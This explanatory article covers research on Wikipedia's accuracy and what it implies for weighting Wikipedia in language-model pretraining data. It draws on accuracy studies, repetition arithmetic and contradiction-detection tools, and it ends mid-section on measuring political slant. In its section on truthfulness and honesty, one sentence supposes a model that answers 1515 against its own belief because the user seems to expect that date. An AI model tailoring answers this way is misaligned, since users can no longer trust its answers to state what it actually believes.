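# What Wikipedia accuracy research implies for curating truthful pretraining data

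## How Wikipedia's text enters a language model's training

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have been writing since 2001. The English edition has about seven million articles, and almost anyone can edit almost any of them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by processing trillions of words, and developers who publish their training sources usually include Wikipedia among them.

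Researchers have been checking Wikipedia's accuracy for more than twenty years, and hardly any other large source of training text has a comparable record. That makes Wikipedia the natural place to ask whether a source's measured reliability should determine whether developers include its text, how often they repeat it, and whether they mark where it came from.

The errors can be very small. François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman born in 1492, received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) identifies a Wikipedia table that dated the title's creation to 1492, 23 years too early. A model trained on that version of Wikipedia is trained on the wrong date too.

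### How an article is made

Only registered users can start an article. Other people then rewrite it, and on most pages their edits appear immediately, without prior review. The software keeps every earlier version, so editors can easily undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version, which is called a revert. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about wording and evidence until they reach rough agreement or lose interest. No expert has the last word. Wikipedia relies instead on a rule that editors should cite a published source for any claim that somebody might challenge. This makes claims checkable but doesn't ensure they are true, since an article that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake still follows the rule.

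Volunteers also grade the articles, from "stub", which is often a few sentences long, up to "featured article". An article becomes a featured article only after other editors have examined it in an open discussion. Most articles are near the bottom of the scale. Grades can become outdated, because they describe the article as it was when someone last assessed it.

Wikipedia has several defences against vandalism. ClueBot NG, a program that has run since 2010, uses machine learning to estimate whether a new edit is vandalism and reverts the ones it rates as likely. An edit filter checks for phrases that vandals typically use. Human volunteers patrol a live list of recent changes, and registered users keep watchlists of pages they care about. Administrators can also restrict who edits a page. Semi-protection shuts out accounts less than four days old or with fewer than ten edits, a stricter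 level requires thirty days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. Most of this attention goes to pages about celebrities, controversies and current events. All of these defences work better against obscenities than against wrong dates, because an edit that changes 1515 to 1492 looks like many legitimate edits.

Developers train on a snapshot of Wikipedia, a copy of its text at one date. An article's text does not include its old versions or its talk page, which holds the quality grade, so most of the apparatus just described is lost. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data, describes how the developers used a tool to strip out the markup and then discarded every document of 25 words or fewer. In the plain prose that remains, an article that a dozen people argued over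 looks much like one that nobody has reread since its first week.

### Pretraining and the arithmetic of repetition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Wikipedia and Wikibooks text behind one Ai2 model, for instance, comes to 3.16 billion words and 3.7 billion tokens. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that does come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

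loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 (using natural logarithms); at 0.5 it is 0.69. The loss depends only on this probability, so when the text gives 1492 as the date of the duchy, the loss falls as the model makes 1492 more probable, whether or not the date is correct.

Later stages of training use smaller, more carefully chosen collections. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which announced a set of small open models in November 2026, describes a typical sequence. The models are pretrained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on their size, then trained on 100 billion tokens of curated text and another 100 billion to extend the length of document they can handle.

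Developers control how much each source contributes through its mixture weight, the share of training tokens that they draw from it. This can be far larger than the source's share of the raw text, because they can run through the same text more than once. One full pass over a source is an epoch, and the number of passes follows from three quantities:

epochs over a source = mixture weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

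The recipe for Soofi S, a German and English model that a publicly funded German consortium trained in the spring of 2026, allows a worked example, because Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list every source with its size. English Wikipedia supplies 10 billion tokens. The pool for the first phase holds 23,051 billion, and Wikipedia's mixture weight in it is 0.217%. So:

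0.00217 × 23,051 billion ÷ 10 billion = 5.0 epochs

Wikipedia made up only 0.06% of the raw text, so repetition multiplied its share by about three and a half. The developers stopped the first phase after roughly 20 trillion tokens, short of the full pool, so the formula gives 4.3 passes instead of five. A second phase of 6.58 trillion tokens added about two more. The token counts for individual sources are approximate because they come from different tokenizers. Over the whole run, a false sentence in that snapshot therefore went through training about six times, as often as the true sentences around it.

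### Four routes from the encyclopedia to the model

The mixture weight covers only the Wikipedia snapshot that the developer downloads and trains on. Wikipedia's text also enters the training data through other sites that copy it and writers who paraphrase it. In 2005 someone inserted false and defamatory statements into the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler. They stayed up for about four months, and after editors replaced the article, they remained for another three weeks on Answers.com and Reference.com, which took their text directly from Wikipedia. Developers remove many such copies. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 started with 38.7 billion web documents and removed exact duplicates, then near-identical pages, such as those that differ only in a header or footer, and then repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion. However, this method keeps one version of each page and does not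 treat paraphrases as duplicates.

Developers now produce some paraphrases themselves. One family of synthetic text in the Soofi S recipe includes Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content, along with artificial mathematics and competition problems. Droste and colleagues gave the whole family 5.9% of the first phase, about 27 times the share of English Wikipedia. The totals don't show how much of that text derives from Wikipedia, but a rewrite would normally keep a wrong date. The recipe also includes machine-translated English web pages, so an error in English can reappear in German.

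The third route is indirect. Most web text is poor training material, so developers sort it with a quality filter, a small program that learns from examples of good and bad text and then scores every page. If the good examples come from Wikipedia, it influences which other pages are selected. OpenAI included Wikipedia among its good examples for GPT-3 in 2020. For the first LLaMA in 2023, Meta used the pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references, so its filter favored pages resembling the sources that Wikipedia's editors choose. Wikipedia has less of this influence in at least one current recipe. The filter in *Olmo 3* takes its good examples from collections of chatbot conversations and instructions and from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations that people wrote for one another on Reddit. None of these filters tests whether a page is accurate, and their effects have to be assessed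 separately from the source of their examples.

The fourth route is through answer keys, because many tests of a model's knowledge take their correct answers from Wikipedia articles. Semnani and colleagues observe that the people who build these tests usually assume Wikipedia is consistent, and that some of the keys contradict other Wikipedia pages. The Châtellerault date comes from one of these tests. Its key correctly marks as supported the statement that the duke received the title in 1515, but a checker who found the faulty table first could have marked it as refuted.

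Answer keys affect training because developers use test results to choose their data. To set the data mixture for *Olmo 3*, Ai2 trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. It measured how well each model predicted the correct answers on a suite of tests, fitted a statistical model that relates mixture weights to scores, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The wider test suite includes SQuAD and Natural Questions, two question-answering sets whose answers come from Wikipedia. This method will tend to favor text that helps a model reproduce Wikipedia's statements, whether or not they are true.

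### Has Wikipedia's share fallen?

Wikipedia's share of the data used in the main stage of training has fallen steeply. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported 4.5% for LLaMA, across twenty languages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) listed 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a pretraining mix of about 3.9 trillion, or 0.1%, with web pages making up more than 95%. In *Olmo 3* the figure is 0.04%.

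| Model and stage | Training tokens | Wikipedia's share | Passes over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 3% | 3.4 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.4 trillion | 4.5% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B (2025), pretraining | 4 trillion | 0.1% | 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025), pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Soofi S (2026), first phase | 20 trillion | 0.22% | 4.3 |
| Soofi S (2026), second phase | 6.6 trillion | 0.32% | 2.1 |

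Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen mostly because the rest of the data has grown. Training runs are now twenty to ninety times as long as GPT-3's, and Wikipedia has not grown to match. Multiplying Wikipedia's share by the length of the training run gives about 63 billion Wikipedia tokens for LLaMA and about 64 billion for the two phases of Soofi S. By that measure, the newer model had about as much exposure to Wikipedia as the older one, but mixed with about nineteen times as much other text.

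Olmo 3's developers used only 2.51 billion of their 3.69 billion tokens of encyclopedic text in pretraining, so the model did not see all of it even once. In contrast, it went through their code collection three times and their mathematical web pages more than four times. The developers explain that a small source, even a valuable one, may not have much effect at that scale and is better kept for the next stage of training, a reason unrelated to the text's quality.

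Wikipedia's weight can still be high in that next stage. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data, reproduces the mixtures used to train OLMo 2 after pretraining. Wikipedia makes up 7.11%, 3.57% and 4.86% of three alternative mixes, with four passes over its text in the last. Applying the formula in reverse gives mix sizes of roughly 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. Wikipedia therefore made up a thousandth of the pretraining text but up to a fourteenth of the text near the end of training, when developers are reducing the size of each adjustment to the model and, according to Droste and colleagues, high-value text consolidates best. The increase is smaller in Nemotron 3 Nano, the NVIDIA model whose design Soofi S copies, where Wikipedia's share rises from 0.6% in the first phase to 1.3% in the second.

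A single percentage for Wikipedia's share can therefore be very misleading, and current developers disagree on the right amount. In the main stage alone, Soofi S's training made about six times as many passes over Wikipedia as Olmo 3's did.

A new model may reuse its predecessors' Wikipedia text. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first model in Ai2's series, lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The reports on its two successors list almost the same number because all three models took their Wikipedia text from Dolma, Ai2's open corpus. For *Olmo 3*, that text ends in March 2023, while the web pages in the training data run to December 2024. An editor's correction from the summer of 2023 could therefore reach the model only through a copy among the web pages.

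### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

People often use three words interchangeably to describe what better data should improve, and one example can show how they differ. Suppose someone asks a model when the title Duke of Châtellerault began, and it answers "1492" and puts its confidence at 90%.

An answer is truthful if it is true, and this one is not. An answer is honest if it states what the speaker believes, with the confidence the speaker has. A model's "belief" here just means the answer its probabilities favour, so this answer is honest if they do put 90% on 1492. An answer can also be truthful but dishonest, as it would be if a model whose probabilities favour 1492 answered 1515 because the question's wording suggests that the user expects that date.

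A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so one answer cannot show whether it is. If about ninety of a hundred answers given at 90% confidence are right, the model is well calibrated, and Châtellerault is one of the ten or so expected misses. If only sixty are right, the model is overconfident, though each answer may still have been an honest report.

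Cleaner text affects truthfulness, honesty and calibration to different degrees. Correcting the table would remove one cause of an untruthful answer but would not make the model more honest. Calibration is harder to improve, because the model would have to be less confident on subjects where its sources are poor, and plain prose without grades, references or edit history offers few clues about which subjects those are.

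Developers could account for a source's reliability in three ways. They could select text by dropping sources that fall below some standard, or set mixture weights so that the model trains more times on sources with fewer errors. They could also leave the mixture alone and attach a source label, such as a web address, to each document, and let the model learn how reliable text with that label tends to be. The mixing procedure behind *Olmo 3* uses test scores and the supply of tokens, but not the error rate of any source. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on Ai2's corpus, reports an early trial that doubled the weight of Wikipedia, books and academic papers. It evaluated the change by how well small models predicted other text, which also doesn't measure truth.

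Whether developers should select, weight or label text by its measured reliability depends partly on what other text would be displaced. Extra passes over Wikipedia help only if it is more accurate than the text they displace, on the subjects where the model needs help, and if the model's output follows the more reliable source when its sources conflict.

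## How accurate Wikipedia is and what the studies counted

A developer deciding how often to repeat Wikipedia in pretraining data would want to know its error rate. Published figures run from 0.3% to 90%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The rate may be per article, per word or per atomic fact, which is a short statement that carries one piece of information and can be checked on its own. Some researchers count only false statements as errors, while others include missing information or statements that contradict each other.

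### The *Nature* comparison

The journal Nature published the best-known test in December 2005. Its reporters chose topics from a broad range of sciences, took the matching articles from the Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica websites, and sent 50 pairs to experts without saying which encyclopedia each article came from. They asked each expert to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and received 42 usable reviews. Nature's news staff then tallied the reported problems, leaving out some that they thought wouldn't matter to an ordinary reader.

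The totals were 162 for Wikipedia and 123 for Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. The experts also reported four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. *Nature* concluded that Wikipedia's science articles came close to Britannica's in accuracy.

The errors were spread very unevenly. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's article on Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's. Some were small, such as calling Mendeleev the 14th child in the family instead of the 13th. This pair of articles accounts for 11 of Wikipedia's 39 additional errors. Without it, Wikipedia has 24% more errors than Britannica instead of 32% more. *Nature* gave no margin of error, which would have been wide with 42 pairs.

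Britannica's editors went through the published comments and demanded a retraction. Many of their objections in Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) concern the text that the experts received. The articles on Dolly the sheep and the scientist Stephen Wolfram came from Britannica's yearbooks, and the one on ethanol came from an encyclopedia for younger readers. The article on the aldol reaction, a way of joining carbon compounds, was pieced together from two Britannica articles and a linking passage that *Nature*'s editors had evidently written. The expert on lipids received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article and complained that it left out topics the rest of the article covered.

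Britannica also objected that *Nature* hadn't checked its reviewers' claims. One reviewer marked "Crotone", the preferred spelling of an Italian town's name, as a misspelling of "Crotona". Other complaints were matters of editorial taste. A reviewer wanted the chemical equation for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, but Britannica's editors thought a description in words was enough for a general reader. They added that even by *Nature*'s own figures, Wikipedia had a third more errors than Britannica, which they didn't consider "close".

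*Nature* (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had set out to compare the two websites and that Britannica's site had returned the yearbook and student articles when the reporters searched for the chosen topics. The reporters had used excerpts from both encyclopedias in a few cases to keep the lengths comparable. *Nature* conceded that it hadn't checked the experts' claims and that some might be wrong, but the experts didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both alike. It also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half the points. Britannica then bought newspaper advertisements attacking the article, and *Nature* answered those and stood by its story.

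*Nature*'s point about blind review explains why mistaken complaints shouldn't have favored either encyclopedia, but they could still have distorted the ratio between the error totals. Suppose 60 of the complaints about each encyclopedia were mistaken. The totals would then be 102 for Wikipedia and 63 for Britannica, so Wikipedia would have 62% more errors instead of 32%. Mistaken complaints that fall equally on both sides make the two look more alike than they are. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that Wikipedia's science articles had more errors than Britannica's in 2005, but weak evidence about how many more. Four serious errors on each side are too few to support any comparison.

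It is also unclear whether Wikipedia or Britannica had more errors per word. According to The Signpost (2005), a newspaper written by and for Wikipedia's editors, *Nature* had tried to choose articles of similar length and had sometimes trimmed material such as reference lists. Editors who tried to reconstruct the sample missed some of the pages that Britannica's website treats as parts of one article, so they at first thought that Wikipedia's articles were longer, which would have meant fewer errors for the amount of text. Steven G. Johnson, an editor who tried to correct for this, was still "mystified" by some of the differences in length.

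### History, politics and medicine

Later comparisons covered other subjects, and their findings apply to Wikipedia as it was at the time. In 2006 the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans with those in Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia, and American National Biography Online. He found clear factual errors in only four of the 25 and thought Wikipedia surprisingly accurate on names, dates and events. His complaints were mostly about the writing, which gave too much room to trivial details and offered little interpretation.

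Lucy Holman Rector, a librarian, got a much less favorable result in 2008 when she checked nine Wikipedia history articles against Britannica and two specialist reference works. She found inaccuracies in eight of them and put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, against 95 to 96% for the other sources. Extra training passes over Wikipedia's history articles would be a bad idea if that figure held for all of them, but nine articles are a very small sample. Rector also reported major flaws in at least two of the nine, which could lower the average considerably. Rosenzweig found far fewer errors two years earlier in biographies on similar subjects. The results probably differ because Rector and Rosenzweig chose different articles and didn't read them equally strictly.

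In 2011, the political scientist Adam Brown examined a much larger sample of thousands of articles about candidates, elections and officeholders in the United States. When an article existed, it was almost always accurate, but omissions were extremely common. Coverage was good for recent or prominent subjects but poor for older or more obscure ones. Brown assessed accuracy and completeness, not partisan bias.

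In a 2014 *PLOS ONE* study, Jona Kräenbring and colleagues also found that Wikipedia was more accurate than complete. They compared its information on 100 drugs with that in standard pharmacology textbooks and found it 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. At those rates, Wikipedia would lack about 65 of every 400 pieces of information in the textbooks and get about one wrong. The study judged Wikipedia against the textbooks, so it could not catch errors that appeared in both. It also couldn't show how long Wikipedia takes to add a new safety warning.

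Critics of Wikipedia tend to cite another medical study from 2014. Robert Hasty and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of the American Osteopathic Association*, examined Wikipedia's articles on the ten most costly medical conditions in the United States. Two reviewers independently identified the factual assertions in each article and checked them against the peer-reviewed literature. The disagreement with that literature was statistically significant in nine of the ten articles, all except the one on concussion.

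News reports turned this into the claim that nine out of ten of Wikipedia's health articles contain errors. Four writers, including the physician and Wikipedia editor James Heilman, objected in "Is Wikipedia's medical content really 90% wrong?", a post for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Nine in ten articles can disagree with the literature somewhere even if the great majority of their statements are correct. The medical literature also disagrees with itself, so a statement that conflicts with one paper may agree with another. Hasty and colleagues had good reason to warn patients, because one wrong statement about treatment may be enough to harm them. For someone choosing training text, the share of statements that are wrong matters more, and the nine-in-ten figure doesn't measure it.

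Reviews of this literature do not give a single accuracy figure either. In 2015, Mostafa Mesgari and colleagues systematically reviewed 110 peer-reviewed publications on Wikipedia's content and reported little consensus on many aspects of it. They treated reliability, comprehensiveness, currency and readability as separate parts of quality, and the studies above show why that is necessary. Wikipedia would score high on reliability and lower on comprehensiveness in both Brown's and Kräenbring's studies. Counting omissions as errors, as *Nature* did, would have produced a much higher error rate from the same articles.

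The difference between omissions and false statements matters more for a model in training than for a reader. A reader who needs to know about a drug's side effect can be misled by an article that omits it, even if every sentence is true. A model trained on that article has no false sentence to reproduce, but it has to learn about the side effect from another source, which may be better or worse. Omissions are therefore mainly a reason to supplement Wikipedia with other sources, while false statements are a reason to give it less weight.

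### GPT-5 reads the featured articles

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, which is one reason these samples are so small. In 2025 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found at least one error in almost every Wikipedia page it was asked about. Tilman Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 Wikipedia edits since 2003, tested this claim in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025). Bayer used featured articles, where the claim seemed least likely to hold because only about 0.1% of articles have that status. The sample was the featured article shown on Wikipedia's main page each day for a month. Bayer asked GPT-5, in Brown's wording, to find at least one error in each article, and then checked every reported error against the sources.

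In 28 of the 31 articles (90%), the model found at least one error that Bayer accepted. Of the 56 errors the model alleged, Bayer accepted 38 (68%), rejected 13, could not settle 4, and set one aside because it depended on how to interpret a date in the article. Bayer's published daily verdicts add up to the same totals.

Most of the confirmed errors were small and specific. An article on an Anglo-Saxon nobleman converted five miles to ten kilometers instead of eight. The article on the historian Jozo Tomasevich stated that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946, but the cited source ruled out only roads for vehicles and mentioned older ones that pack animals used. The article on the Gunpowder Plot, the 1605 conspiracy to blow up the English Parliament, confused the sheriff of Worcestershire with the sheriff of the city of Worcester. Bayer thought a few of the accepted reports were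 nitpicky but considered the vast majority serious and important to correct.

The model's false alarms had several causes. Some came from the way OpenAI's software read the page. For example, the model reported a missing inflation figure and a double comma, but neither error appeared on screen. It also said that a news article did not support the sales figure for a video game, although the figure was in the text. For an ancient siege, it relied on the historian Polybius, whose work is online, and rejected a date that the Wikipedia article had taken from a modern book. An editor who writes about military history warned that this would happen often, because the best sources on many subjects are in print.

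One person judged all of these reports, and not everyone agreed with the judgments. The article on the British fourpence coin said that it and the threepence could not co-exist because they had the same diameter. The model marked this as an error because both had circulated for ten years. Bayer accepted this and corrected the article, but another editor replied that the sentence was a normal way of describing two coins that people kept confusing, and that the correction had introduced a doubt absent from the source. Without that case, the result would be 27 of 31, or 87%.

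Editors argued even more about the headline. Bayer called the sample fairly representative of featured articles. Others pointed out that the editors who schedule the main page aim for variety, while featured articles as a whole are concentrated in certain subjects, and that the sampled articles had become featured more recently than most. The sample also had only 31 articles, so even if it were random, the 95% interval around Bayer's 90% would run from about 75% to 97%. Still, 75% is high for articles that other editors had already reviewed for accuracy.

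The 38 confirmed errors, or 1.2 per article, are a minimum for what the articles contained. The prompt asked for at least one error, and the model usually stopped after one or two. Nobody searched the same articles independently, so the number it missed is unknown.

Some of them would not reach a language model through a typical snapshot either. At least ten of the 38 were in infoboxes (the summary boxes beside an article's text), tables, photo captions or the hidden description of a map, which tools that strip markup may discard. In the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, the infobox listed 70 floors and the opening text gave the correct number, 67, so a snapshot of the prose alone would have left out the error.

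### Contradictions between articles

The conflict over the skyscraper's floor count was easy to find because both numbers were on one page. When the conflicting statements are in different articles, someone checking a single article may never see the conflict. Semnani and colleagues at Stanford built CLAIRE, a program that searches all of English Wikipedia for contradictions like the one about the duchy of Châtellerault.

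CLAIRE runs on a language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 in the main experiments. It starts with one atomic fact, searches for related passages, tables and infoboxes, and uses the results to choose the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also check whether two people with the same name are the same person, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent with something else in the encyclopedia, and a person makes the final decision.

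To estimate how common contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from a snapshot dated November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and manual checks confirmed 23. That gives 23 ÷ 700 = 3.3%. With a sample of this size, the 99% margin is

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 ÷ 700) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%.

The researchers describe 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. In a test on a separate set of 478 difficult facts that people had already labeled, CLAIRE gave an inconsistent fact a higher score than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking the flags by hand removes the false alarms, which were nearly half of the 44 flags, but doesn't find the contradictions that CLAIRE failed to flag.

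Inconsistencies also aren't easy for people to find unaided. In a trial, eight experienced editors each spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with whatever other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE.

Editors mark some contradictions with warning tags at the top of an article or beside a sentence. But *WikiContradict*, a 2024 benchmark quoted in The Signpost (2025), is based on only around 1,200 articles with such tags. *WikiContradict* notes that developers typically remove these tags when they prepare Wikipedia for pretraining, so a model trains on both conflicting statements without the warning.

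#### What kinds of facts conflict

Semnani and colleagues also assembled a larger collection of contradictions, WikiCollide. It contains 331 inconsistent facts from some 50,000 articles that editors have marked as priorities for improvement. Numbers conflict in 54.7% of these facts, and in 23.0% they differ by just one unit, often a year. Logical contradictions account for 17.5%, and conflicting definitions for 10.6%.

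For example, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gave the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives a birth date in February 1902, which makes him 34. The birth date settles this case, but others are less clear. One article dated the first readable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, and another dated it to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. Semnani and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but a third article gives the date as the 28th or 27th century. A model that learned to be unsure between the two would share the experts' uncertainty.

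These 331 facts made up 34.7% of WikiCollide, but the researchers deliberately filled the collection with suspicious facts, so that figure is not an error rate. They began with 89,300 facts and used a simpler program to discard those for which it found no conflicting evidence, which left 1,880. They then removed facts that misrepresented their source paragraphs, which left 955. The confirmed contradictions are 0.4% of the original 89,300. Even if the facts removed in the last step had contained contradictions at the same rate, the figure would be 0.7%, well below 3.3%. The priority articles may be more consistent than the rest of Wikipedia, or the simpler program may have discarded many real contradictions. The paper doesn't establish which, so it would be unwise to apply 3.3% to Wikipedia's most important articles.

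The paper's figures for individual subjects need even more caution. They range from 17.7% for history and 16.9% for everyday life down to 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. All of them are higher than the overall rate of 3.3%, which would be impossible if they measured the same thing. In the appendix, Semnani and colleagues label them as percentages of "potentially inconsistent" claims, meaning facts that CLAIRE had flagged but nobody had yet checked.

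That explains only part of the gap. CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700 sampled facts, or 6.3%. Every subject except mathematics has a rate of at least 9.4%, so the average could be 6.3% only if more than 80% of the facts came from mathematics articles or if many fitted none of the ten subjects. The examples in the appendix raise further doubt. In one, the researchers reject a claim that London's population doubled between 1800 and 1820, citing population estimates but no Wikipedia article that contradicts it. The ranking, with history near the top and mathematics at the bottom, is plausible and agrees with Rector's poor result for history. But the percentages are not error rates, and a developer should not use them to set mixture weights.

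#### Contradictions in answer keys

Semnani and colleagues ran the same check on two test sets that other researchers had built from Wikipedia. FEVEROUS contains claims labeled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Of the claims labeled as supported, 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) conflicted with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. AmbigQA contains questions reworded so that each has a single answer. In 4.0% of its examples (plus or minus 1.1 points), another part of Wikipedia contradicted that answer.

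The figure for FEVEROUS may be higher because its claims often combine several facts, and a claim conflicts with Wikipedia if any one of them does. If 3.3% of single facts are inconsistent, about 7.3% of claims that combine a little over two facts each would be inconsistent, even if the articles were no worse.

If two training mixtures score a few points apart on such tests, the difference may therefore come from errors in the answer key.

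### From errors per article to errors per fact

Bayer's 90% and CLAIRE's 3.3% may look incompatible, but they use different units. If a share *p* of facts is faulty and the faults are scattered evenly, the share of articles with at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of facts in an article. With *p* at 3.3%, an article needs only 69 facts to have a 90% chance of containing at least one faulty one. Long articles need a far lower rate. If an article has 1,000 facts, 90% is what one would expect when just 0.23% of facts are faulty.

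The same reasoning applies to *Nature*'s figures. If faults were scattered at random, an average of 3.9 per article would mean that about 98% of Wikipedia's science articles had at least one. For Britannica, with an average of 2.9, the figure would be about 95%. Faults cluster, as the Mendeleev article shows, so the true shares were probably lower. But a headline announcing errors in 90% of articles could also have been written about a professionally edited encyclopedia.

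To convert errors per article into errors per fact, one has to know how many facts an article contains. WikiCollide offers a rough guide. Its creators took 10,000 passages of between 100 and 320 characters, and GPT-4o split them into 89,300 atomic facts, about nine per passage. A passage in the middle of that range has about 35 words, so there is roughly one fact for every four words. This is denser than it sounds, because a single sentence about a person may contain a name, an office, a place and a date, each of which makes a separate fact. The conversion is then:

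errors per fact = errors per article × words per fact ÷ words per article

Nobody has settled how long the articles in the *Nature* comparison were. If they averaged 1,000 words, Wikipedia's rate was 3.9 × 4 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.5%, and Britannica's was about 1.2%. The rates would double at 500 words and halve at 2,000. These rates overstate falsehood because *Nature*'s totals include omissions, which aren't false statements. For Bayer's test, an assumed length of 4,000 words gives 1.2 × 4 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.12%, which is too low because the model stopped looking for errors so early.

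| Study | What it counted | Published result | Faults per 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2005 | False or misleading statements and omissions | 3.9 per article | About 1.5, assuming 1,000-word articles |
| Rector, 2008 | Inaccuracies in nine history articles | 20% | 20, if each checked statement was one fact |
| Kräenbring and colleagues, 2014 | Conflicts with pharmacology textbooks | 0.3% | 0.3, if each checked statement was one fact |
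| Bayer, 2025 | Errors that GPT-5 reported and one editor accepted | 1.2 per article | At least 0.12, assuming 4,000-word articles |
| Semnani and colleagues, 2025 | Facts that conflict with another fact in Wikipedia | 3.3% | At least 3.3 |

The last row gives the share of facts that are inconsistent with another fact, not the share that are false. When two facts about the same thing contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. CLAIRE counts both as inconsistent, so in the Châtellerault case it would count the correct date as well as the wrong one. If every contradiction paired a true fact with a false one, half of the inconsistent facts, or about 1.6% of all facts, would be false.

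The share of false statements could be lower or higher than 3.3%. One wrong table may conflict with five correct articles, which makes six facts inconsistent but only one false. When editors have copied a wrong number into several articles, most of the inconsistent facts may be false. A false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts isn't counted at all, although it may be the most harmful kind for a model because the encyclopedia contains no competing version.

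The rough figure of four words per fact also casts doubt on the most quoted number from this research. Semnani and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia contains between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts, which implies a total of about 2.4 billion facts. But the plain text of Wikipedia and Wikibooks that Ai2 used has 3.16 billion words, little more than one per fact. At four words per fact, the total is about 0.8 billion facts, and 3.3% of that is around 26 million. Tables and infoboxes, which plain text mostly leaves out, would add some more. The percentage from the sample doesn't depend on this total, so it is the safer figure to use.

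Excluding Rector's nine articles, these results suggest that a reasonable guess for English Wikipedia is between a few false statements per thousand facts and a few per hundred. The range is wide partly because subjects differ and partly because the researchers used different methods, and it is too wide to justify fine adjustments to a mixture weight.

The comparison that matters most for mixture weights is between Wikipedia and ordinary web pages, because extra passes over Wikipedia mostly displace those pages in pretraining. Even a precise rate for Wikipedia wouldn't provide that comparison. The experts compared Wikipedia with Britannica, textbooks and medical journals, which all have professional editors or reviewers. Wikipedia is very likely more accurate than the average web page, but none of these studies tested that. CLAIRE's method wouldn't transfer directly, since web pages contradict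 one another for many reasons besides error, including age and differences of opinion. A fairer test would draw atomic facts at random from Wikipedia and the filtered web pages, then have the same people check them against outside sources without knowing where each fact came from.

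## How slant and gaps vary by topic and language

An article can mislead without containing a false statement. It can use one party's vocabulary, dwell on a politician's scandals or leave out half of a dispute. Slant is this kind of systematic bias in wording, emphasis or selection, and counting false statements won't detect it.

Slant is harder to measure than error, because someone first has to decide what a neutral text would look like. Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy tells editors to cover the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, point out that this asks for an impartial summary of those sources. If the sources are mostly hostile to a subject, an article that follows the policy will be too. Most of these researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation,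 the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, so they have a stake in that reading. Their main advice is still sound: a finding of bias means little until readers know what the researcher compared Wikipedia with.

### Counting party phrases

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared it with Britannica. On June 8, 2012, they collected 70,668 Wikipedia articles on US politics and found 3,918 that had a counterpart in Britannica's online edition. An earlier draft, *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?* (2014), gives the fullest account of the scoring, which they adapted from a method for newspapers:

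1. Take the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in the US Congress, and find 1,000 phrases that separate Democrats from Republicans. Democrats said "war in Iraq" and "trade deficit" more often, while Republicans said "illegal immigration" and "border security".
2. Give each phrase a value, negative if Democrats favor it and positive if Republicans do.
3. Add up the values of the phrases in an article to get its slant. Scores in this sample ran from −0.61 to 0.62.
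4. Drop the minus sign to get what Greenstein and Zhu call bias, the distance from zero in either direction.

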